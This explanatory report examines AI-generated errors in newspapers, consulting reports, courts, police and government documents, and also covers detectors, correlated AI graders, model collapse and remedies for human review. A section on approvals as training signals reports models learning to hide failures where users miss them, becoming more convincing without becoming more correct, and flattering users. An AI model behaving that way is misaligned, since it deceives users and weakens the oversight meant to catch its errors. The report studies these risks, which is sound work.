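Readers noticed the fake books and spread photos of the page online. A Book Riot editor searched her library's newspaper database to confirm that the page was real. King Features fired Buscaglia, who said in NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) that the fault was entirely his. He was at fault, but two organisations had also put the list in front of readers without noticing that most of it was invented.

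### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for unemployed people who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors found by a welfare academic, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as Chris Rudge of Sydney University. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title and cited it to support a point about software design, though the article was about conditions on benefits.

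According to letters that the department, DEWR, later released, it had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to complete and format citations, and to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes". Completing a citation means filling in a missing title or page number, and a language model can fill the gap with something plausible that doesn't exist, so this work needs checking even though formatting sounds clerical. The court case was the one in which the government had conceded that a Robodebt debt was invalid, so the errors affected a key precedent for this kind of system.

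The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price, and Deloitte refunded it. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings, which is plausible because the findings were mainly about how a computer system worked. But if the firm could replace the sources without changing any conclusion, the conclusions had depended little on those sources, and readers who took the footnotes as support were misled.

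### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. They cited at least six decisions that no court had made, according to the summary of the judgment in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the two lawyers who had filed them stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had misled the court after the challenge.

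A lawyer who finds a case in a legal database has at least opened it. These lawyers had skipped that step, partly because their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

People whom courts trust more have since cited invented cases too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi for which a law clerk had used AI. The order cited a nonexistent decision and relied on declarations by nonexistent people. The court called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 an appeals court assigned the case to another judge.

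### A football match that never took place

The best-documented case to emerge in 2026 concerns a football match in Birmingham. In October 2025 the city's safety advisory group decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. It relied heavily on West Midlands Police, who presented the fans as unusually dangerous. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United, which had never taken place.

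*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is a report to the Home Secretary by the chief inspector of constabulary. An interviewee told his inspectors that a match cited in one force's report came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force's intelligence unit should have validated the material, but some of it bypassed the unit, and the unit's commander took no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force still approved it.

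The group made its decision on 16 October, before the invented match appeared in any document, so the match did not cause the ban. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, found that some key claims about violence around a 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of these claims were in a letter the police sent to the group's chair on 10 October.

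People had exaggerated other parts of the police report without using AI. The police wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning that the force too readily accepted information that fitted its view of the fans. That bias would also make an invented match easy to accept.

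The Dutch police disputed some of the force's claims when the Sunday Times asked about them in November. MPs then questioned Guildford. On 1 December he denied that the match came from an AI search and attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The MPs accepted that he had not known it was wrong, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He has since left his post. In August 2026 the police watchdog announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). It has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

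### A policy on AI

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy with unchecked references in two meetings in March and April 2026, according to African News Agency (2026). The government published the draft on 10 April and withdrew it on 26 April, after journalists questioned its references. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the policy called for "vigilant human oversight" and that at least 10% of its academic references were fictitious.

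The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, thought the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without verification. Fasken (2026) records that he promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Cabinet approval gave the document more authority, but it was not a check on the citations because ministers can't be expected to look up footnotes.

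### Who found the errors

| Case | Check that failed or was missing | Who exposed the error | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading list | Writer looks up the books | Readers | The writer's job |
| Deloitte | Staff copy citations from the sources | An academic and a journalist | A$97,587 |
| Avianca brief | Lawyers read the cases they cite | Opposing lawyers and the judge | $5,000 |
| West Midlands Police | Intelligence unit validates the material | A newspaper, MPs and inspectors | A misconduct investigation of five people |
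| South African policy | Department verifies its references | Journalists | The draft policy |

Outsiders exposed the error in all five cases, but these cases can't show how often reviewers catch errors. The public never hears about an invented book that an editor deletes before publication, so published cases are almost bound to be ones that the responsible reviewer missed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) similarly notes that we see only the court cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it.

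But the organisations also had time to find the errors after publication. Deloitte had seven weeks between the date of its report and the journalist's email, and there is no sign that anyone at the firm or the department checked the footnotes in that time.

Most of these errors were also easy to confirm, since anyone can search a library catalogue for a title. The misuse of Carney's article was harder to spot because someone had to know what it argued. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent obvious fabrications, and similar documents may contain subtler mistakes that no specialist has yet caught.

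### Counting court decisions

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which the court discussed AI use in more than a passing way and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the list and found that 885 of the American entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) reports that a British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

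The database does not rely on AI detectors, because a judge has usually established that a citation is fake. It is less certain that AI produced the citation. The database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. This probably matters little, since lawyers rarely invented whole cases before chatbots, but some entries may be the result of carelessness or fraud without AI.

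Totals also vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library found warnings about unverifiable citations on 889 cases in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw, two legal databases.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions on Charlotin's list at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The list had 1,455 by 17 May 2026, an increase of about five a day, and it grew at about the same rate until October. Additions are an imperfect guide to the trend because Charlotin may find older decisions late. However, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) also shows the problem still growing, with 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 compared with 526 in all of 2025.

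These examples don't establish a rate, because American courts receive tens of millions of cases a year and nobody knows how many filings contain AI text or how many fake citations went unnoticed. Judges may also have become more alert, which would raise the number caught even if lawyers were no more careless than before.

### Machine-written peer reviews

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review each paper before accepting it. In November 2025 Nature reported that about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, appeared to be entirely machine-written. The estimate came from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. Pangram offered to scan the reviews after Graham Neubig, an AI researcher outside the organisation responsible for them, asked for help online.

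Each paper received about four reviews. If the 21% of reviews that were machine-written were spread at random, about 61% of papers (1 − 0.79⁴) got at least one.

Pangram trains its detector on human texts and on machine-written texts about the same subjects. To measure false alarms, it ran the detector on reviews for the 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT, and reported that it classified none as fully machine-written. This is the right kind of test because the reviews come from the same community and discuss the same sort of work. But the old reviews are public, and if the training data included similar ones, the test was easier than the real task.

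*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), an earlier study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, analyzed a conference's reviews as a whole instead of classifying each one. The researchers measured how often certain words appeared in reviews by people and in reviews by a language model, then found the mixture of the two that best matched all the conference's reviews. They estimated that a language model had written or substantially modified about 10.6% of the text in reviews for ICLR 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those by reviewers who were less likely to reply to authors afterwards.

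This pattern suggests that hurried reviewers are handing the work to chatbots, but neither method can show whether a reviewer read the paper. One reviewer may study it for two hours and have a chatbot turn her notes into fluent English, while another pastes in the file and submits the output, and both reviews might look machine-written.

Human reviewers don't necessarily check everything either. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported over 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS had accepted. The affected papers were about 1% of the 4,841 it scanned, and each had gone through several reviewers.

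### Newspapers and the web

Jenna Russell and colleagues ran Pangram's AI detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). The detector classified about 9% as partly or fully machine-written, with higher shares at smaller local papers. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Two of the researchers work for Pangram, which benefits if people trust its detector.

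Estimates for the whole web are much higher. In October 2025 the marketing company Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and classified an article as AI-written if a detector attributed more than half of its text to AI. By that measure, about half of new articles since late 2024 were AI-written. The true share is probably lower, because many sites, including large news sites, block the archive. Graphite also found that people wrote 86% of the articles that rank in Google's search results, so readers see much less AI text than websites publish.

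Estimates of how much web text is AI-generated also depend on the definition used. The search-marketing company Ahrefs examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely machine-written.

### How false alarms inflate a small share

Detectors sometimes flag text that a person wrote, and when little of the text is machine-written, these false alarms can make up much of what is flagged. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles, a machine wrote 20 of them, and the detector finds 18 of those.

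| False alarm rate | Machine-written articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Apparent AI share | Share of flagged articles that a person wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (roughly Pangram's claim) | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 2.8% | 35% |
| 4.2% (Graphite's own test) | 18 | 41.2 | 5.9% | 70% |

The true share is 2% in every row. The least accurate detector makes the newspaper's AI use look three times as high as it is, and most of the writers it flags did not use AI.

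The same detector would be good enough for Graphite's purpose. If 500 of the 1,000 articles were machine-written, the detector would flag 450 of those and 21 of the human ones, putting the apparent machine-written share at 47%. The newspaper estimate of 9% is also fairly reliable if Pangram's false alarm rate is that low.

A detector's error rate on one kind of text may not hold for another. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Newer detectors are better, but a university or conference needs much stronger evidence to punish someone than a researcher needs to estimate a trend.

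### Wikipedia's rule

Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff (2024) used two detectors to estimate how many new Wikipedia articles were AI-generated. They set each detector to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. Each then flagged over 5% of the English articles created in August 2024, so false alarms can account for only about one percentage point of that. The flagged articles were usually of lower quality, and many were self-promotional.

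In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could immediately delete pages that showed signs of unreviewed machine-written text, without the usual discussion of about a week. The signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user, such as an offer to expand the article, and references that can't exist. Volunteers don't rely on detectors when they delete these articles.

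This rule avoids the false-alarm problem quite well because it depends on whether the author read the article carefully enough to remove the obvious mistakes, not on whether a machine wrote it. Authors who do so can easily escape the rule, even if they miss a subtler error.

In March 2026 the English Wikipedia adopted a broader rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for copy-editing one's own text. This rule is harder to enforce than a narrower one because volunteers have to judge whether a model wrote text that contains no obvious blunders.

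### Checking without pay

When an author skips a check, someone else may have to do it. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. Confirming that they exist might take two minutes each, or 40 minutes in total. Reading them to see whether they support the argument might take 15 minutes each, or five hours. If the lawyer who filed the brief didn't do this work, as he should have, the opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk may both have to, and the opposing lawyer's client may have to pay for that lawyer's time.

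Judges have complained that fake citations distract them from the merits of cases, and fines rarely compensate for this. The median fine was $3,000 among the American cases involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar figure.

Many of the people who find these errors are unpaid. They include Wikipedia's volunteers, the readers who looked up the summer books, and the people misrepresented in the texts. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts who did not exist, and it had to find and publicise the errors itself, according to its post on Techdirt. The non-profit Free Law Project builds free tools for checking citations, as Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

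Readers tend to assume that an editor has read what a newspaper prints, but even a careful newspaper can miss an error. Willison quotes a New York Times correction explaining that a remark attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI-generated summary of his views.

An error that nobody catches can also spread into later texts. The judge in the Avianca case attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text to their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited, then removed it within days. Three years later, only one other court had cited the fake opinion, while disciplining a lawyer for inventing cases.

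Courts contained this error well because the judge had watermarked the opinion and librarians were paying attention. Academic publishing has weaker protection. Google Scholar lists some works that it knows only from other papers' references, so an invented article that several papers cite can get an entry of its own and look real to the next author. (AI text also becomes training data for later models, which is a separate problem.)

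### Mistakes before AI

Defenders of AI-assisted writing can point out that people published many errors without it. Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge (2015) pooled studies of medical journals and found that about 25% of references misrepresented the cited source in some way, and about 12% did so seriously. In Scott Maier's 2005 study of American newspapers, people who had been sources for local news and feature stories found errors in 61% of them.

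Phantom references aren't new. Anne-Wil Harzing, a management scholar, traced a nonexistent article, "The art of writing a scientific article", that nearly 400 papers had cited. A publisher had made it up to show authors how to format a reference, and people had apparently left the example in their own lists, where authors, reviewers and editors all missed it.

Much AI-assisted text is probably checked. Hicks cites a survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work, and the United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. Only 587 American decisions in the database involve a lawyer. Many fake citations surely go unnoticed, but even if there were 100 times as many cases, most lawyers who use AI would not have had one. Some people who represent themselves may also be better off with an unreliable chatbot than with no help.

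The defence is stronger against the claim that AI ruined a careful system than against the worry about the volume of text. As with pull requests, people can now produce far more than readers and judges have time to check.

Invented sources may be the easiest problem to fix, because software can look up every citation before a document goes out. Legal Reader reports that the company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors in court cases. In 53%, the cited case did not exist, which a lookup would catch. In another 26%, the case was real but the filing misdescribed it. Finding those errors usually still requires someone to read the case.

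## When AI systems label, summarise and grade for one another

The invented books and court cases came to light because people eventually read them, but in some information pipelines nobody reads what the AI produces. A government that receives 10,000 replies to a public consultation could have one model sort them by topic, another summarise each topic, a third grade the summaries, and a program choose which replies an official should see. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the UK government is developing a tool called Consult that does part of this work by extracting themes from replies and showing them to policymakers on a dashboard.

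People used to label data, judge answers, write the text that models learn from, and choose which cases deserve attention. AI systems now do all of this, sometimes by design and sometimes because the person paid to do the work has passed it to a chatbot.

### How errors add up

If a pipeline has five steps and each gets 98% of items right, 9.6% of items will end up with at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵). This assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no step corrects an earlier error. If the same difficult 2% of items went wrong at every step, only 2% would end up with errors.

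Suppose that a checker at the end looks at all 10,000 consultation replies.

| Check at the end | Errors that get through | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 961 | 9.6% |
| Independent checker that misses 20% of errors | 192 | 1.9% |
| Checker that shares the writer's blind spots and misses 60% | 576 | 5.8% |

A second checker, like a second coding agent given the same task, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it independently misses 20% of errors, about 38 of the 192 that the first checker missed will remain, but if it misses the same ones, all 192 will.

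### Who labels the data

A label is an answer attached to an example, such as "abusive" for an online comment. Developers use labels to train and test models, so a wrong label can damage both the model and the test that should reveal the damage. For years, researchers and companies bought labels and survey answers from crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online.

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They logged keystrokes and trained a detector on summaries of the same papers by people and by ChatGPT. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33–46%) appeared to involve AI, depending on how strictly they set the detector. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that 33–35% of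 168 summaries involved AI in a follow-up on Prolific, a similar site. Chatbots are especially good at summarising, so these figures are a poor guide to AI use in other tasks.

The recruitment site matters too. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use it, none appeared to.

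The best evidence so far comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% involved help from ChatGPT, and the share did not rise over time. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

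The 1% is probably too low for these workers, since three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month and the study had no access to those conversations. Even so, it is strong evidence that chatbots do not answer most online research.

The researchers who bought these answers were also reviewers, because they could refuse to pay for bad work. They approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the instructions visibly prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. Some may have paid to avoid a dispute and then discarded the data, so approval doesn't prove that anyone relied on the answers. But workers who break the rule still get paid, so they have little reason to stop.

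In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media in September that several contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives more details. One document indicated that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. One worker claimed that colleagues use AI "all the time", but nobody has published a study that measured how common this is. The people who audit the ratings are not allowed to use AI detectors, because the guidelines call them unreliable, so they look for repetitive phrasing and suspiciously fast work.

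A company can also deliberately bring AI into labelling by showing annotators a model's suggestion and asking them to confirm or change it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but they made them feel more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models tested against those labels scored higher, for some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could take such scores as evidence of a very good model when the annotators had mostly copied its answers.

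### AI graders

An AI grader, or judge, is a model that scores other models' answers or picks the better of two. Developers use its verdicts to compare systems and, increasingly, to replace human ratings in training.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies, as judges. Each model's choice between two answers matched the reference label in 91–93% of comparisons from a general test set. On safety comparisons, the average was 71%, where random guessing would get 50%. So how well AI graders agree with people depends heavily on what they grade.

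A developer who worries about relying on a single judge can ask several and take the majority. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each judge is right more often than not and they err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, each already answered by 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one question. They were all wrong on 51. Even when all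 nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

A standard formula translates shared errors into a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, applied the same formula to a panel of 21.

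| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| SynthAVE: models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These numbers measure how much evidence the votes contain and do not predict accuracy. The SynthAVE panel still beat each of its members. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok got 93.3% right on the general test set, more than any larger mixture that Hossain and colleagues tried on it.

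Using judges from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In SynthAVE, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

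*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average. A rough comparison is the typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 3% of the reference labels are wrong and three good judges all give the true answer on those items, so all three are marked wrong together. If each judge scores 92% overall, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels and found little effect, but they tested only the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Kohli's answers are harder to dismiss because each rests on 100 people, though people also disagree about many of those questions.

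Taken at face value, the figures for GPT, Claude and Grok are close to those for the checker with shared blind spots. If each model is wrong 8% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, then when one is wrong, the probability that another is also wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. If their errors were independent, it would be 8%.

A weaker model would be a more independent checker, since the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. It would repeat about 45% of the leading model's mistakes. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so a small model would also object to about a third of the correct answers, and someone would have to review the objections.

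Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. A developer who uses last year's model to grade this year's could underestimate the improvement.

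### Models that learn from models

Models also write training data for other models. Developers generate some of it deliberately and collect some by accident when they gather web pages.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the danger of training AI models on other models' output in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A model learns from a finite sample that lacks some rare cases. If that model generates the training data for the next one, the missing cases can't reappear, and each generation loses a few more.

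Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare side effect of a drug, and each model learns from 10,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model exactly reproduced the frequencies in its training data, there would be a 37% chance that the first batch never mentioned the side effect and a 73% chance that it had disappeared by the fifth. Real models probably lose it faster, because they tend to favour common wording over rare wording.

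Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

The usual reply is that sensible developers keep the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each round, quality fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that, in a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new AI text replaced all the earlier data. When the AI text was added to the human text instead, the error never exceeded about 1.6 times its starting value, however many generations followed.

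Filtering also helps. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024) showed that keeping only the better synthetic examples can prevent collapse, even if the filter is imperfect. This probably explains much of why synthetic data has worked well in practice. Microsoft, for example, used a large amount of it in 2024 to train Phi-4, a small model that did well on mathematics. A program can check whether a sum or a piece of code is correct, but a filter for history or medical advice may itself be a model that misses the same errors as the one that wrote the examples.

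Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In their theoretical model, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop further training data from improving performance. But this finding assumes that nobody filters the synthetic data.

Given the later work, a general collapse is unlikely as long as developers keep human text in the training data and check what they add. Losing rare knowledge is a more realistic worry, because a model can improve on every common question while losing information about a rare side effect that no test covers. The spread of AI text on the web makes this loss harder to prevent, since developers must first work out which pages people wrote.

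### Approvals as training signals

People can also teach a model badly while they think they are supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which training on careless approvals leads the model to produce plans and summaries that people are more likely to approve carelessly.

The loop can form whenever approval counts as evidence of good work, even if the developer doesn't want careless users. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that a model might learn which failures users tend to miss, and then hide problems there.

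A user's approval in Claude Code may be only weak evidence that a command is safe. Users approve 97% of requests, and the paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. These are different groups, but if both figures held for the same users, an approval would reduce the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 11%.

Nobody appears to have measured the whole loop. That would require tracking users' attention over time, training successive models on their approvals, and testing whether users caught fewer errors with each new model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest first checking whether an agent's style changes as its user shows signs of fatigue. Developers publish little about whether they use permission clicks in training or how much weight they give them.

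Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people limited time to judge the answers. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at answering correctly. People approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Even attentive users may have rewarded the flattery, because people like agreeable answers. Training on approval can therefore make a widely used product worse, though OpenAI reversed the change before a feedback loop could develop.

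### Choosing which cases a person sees

Many organisations combine AI with human review by sending people only the uncertain cases. A reviewer can then catch an error only if the routing step sends her that case.

Yorke tested this by having GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions that members of parliament had put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She ran eight reasonable setups that differed, for example, in whether the prompt included worked examples. Each setup agreed with human coders on between 68.2% and 70.3% of questions, so an office that looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one. But 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup, while repeated runs of the same setup disagreed on 2.78%.

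If an office reviewed only the questions on which the setups disagreed, its reviewers would see 291 questions in Yorke's experiment. They would miss another 191 on which all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Those 191 make up just over half of the standard setup's disagreements with the human coders. Yorke warns that agreement among setups of one model is not independent evidence that their answers are right.

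She does not assume that the human coders were right in all 191 cases. In 2006, an MP asked the prime minister to support women facing violence at home, and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders filed the question under crime. Five setups did the same, and three chose social welfare, which is also reasonable. A reviewer can settle such cases only if someone sends them to her.

Yorke also tried a hypothetical rule that sends every label with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. The rule flagged 36% of the questions under the standard setup and 0.9% when the model had to reason step by step before answering. Across all eight setups, the share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

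| Setup | Questions flagged, of 1,200 | Disagreements with human coders | Of those, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 432 | about 365 | about 239 (65%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11 | about 378 | about 6 (2%) |

Even a perfect reviewer could therefore catch at most 65% of the disagreements under one setup and 2% under the other. Yorke notes that part of the difference may come from how the experiment extracted the score, because when a model reasons first, the score may refer to a word before the final answer. But an office that made the same choice would have no warning, and would still have a policy that a person reviews uncertain cases.

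Routing can also exclude people from consideration altogether. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers judged independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but if one model underrates a good candidate, the others are likely to do the same, and no recruiter would read the CV.

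### The case for removing people

AI labelling can be cheaper and more accurate than the human work it replaces. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than crowd workers at classifying tweets and news articles. It cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

In the same study, two runs of ChatGPT also agreed with each other more often than two trained annotators did. Human labelling has many faults. One contractor told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, so replacing that person with a model loses very little.

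The results vary by task, however. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reviews studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers at identifying emotions or the side of an argument a text supports. It also cites work showing that small changes to the prompt can change the labels, and that models do worse on hate speech and sarcasm, where the meaning depends on context.

Consistency can also be a disadvantage. If 100 crowd workers each misread a few comments in their own way, many of the errors cancel out in an average, but if one model misreads every comment in a certain dialect, the errors all skew the results the same way. A researcher can then mistake the resulting pattern for a finding.

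A mostly automated pipeline may need only a little human work to guard against false conclusions drawn from AI labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that as few as 100 human labels protected better against finding an effect that doesn't exist than elaborate statistical corrections of the AI's labels did. People labelling a sample that small have time to read every item, but they need to do the labelling without seeing the model's answers.

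## Trials of ways to keep human checks working

People who label a sample without seeing the model's answers can't copy its mistakes. One well-known proposal extends this idea to every case by making reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Researchers and regulators have tried or proposed several other remedies, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Remedy | Where people have tried it | Result so far |
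|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Laboratory experiments | Mixed, and no help in a recent trial with doctors |
| Explanations | Laboratory experiments | Help when they make checking easier |
| Accountability | Laboratory experiments, flight simulators | Telling people they are accountable helped students but not pilots |
| Planted errors | Airports, laboratory experiments | Good for measuring, little known about reviewers of AI |
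| Caps on workload | Medical laboratories, airports | Workable, but the effect on errors is unclear |
| Fewer checks, better placed | A randomised trial in breast screening, one experiment on AI-assisted research | Good results in both |
| Comprehension audits | Nowhere yet | Untested |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the machine's should notice when the two disagree and stop to think about why. Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing. Doctors used them before AI, such as checklists or a pause before a diagnosis.

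Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

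| | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing versions | 27% | 57% |

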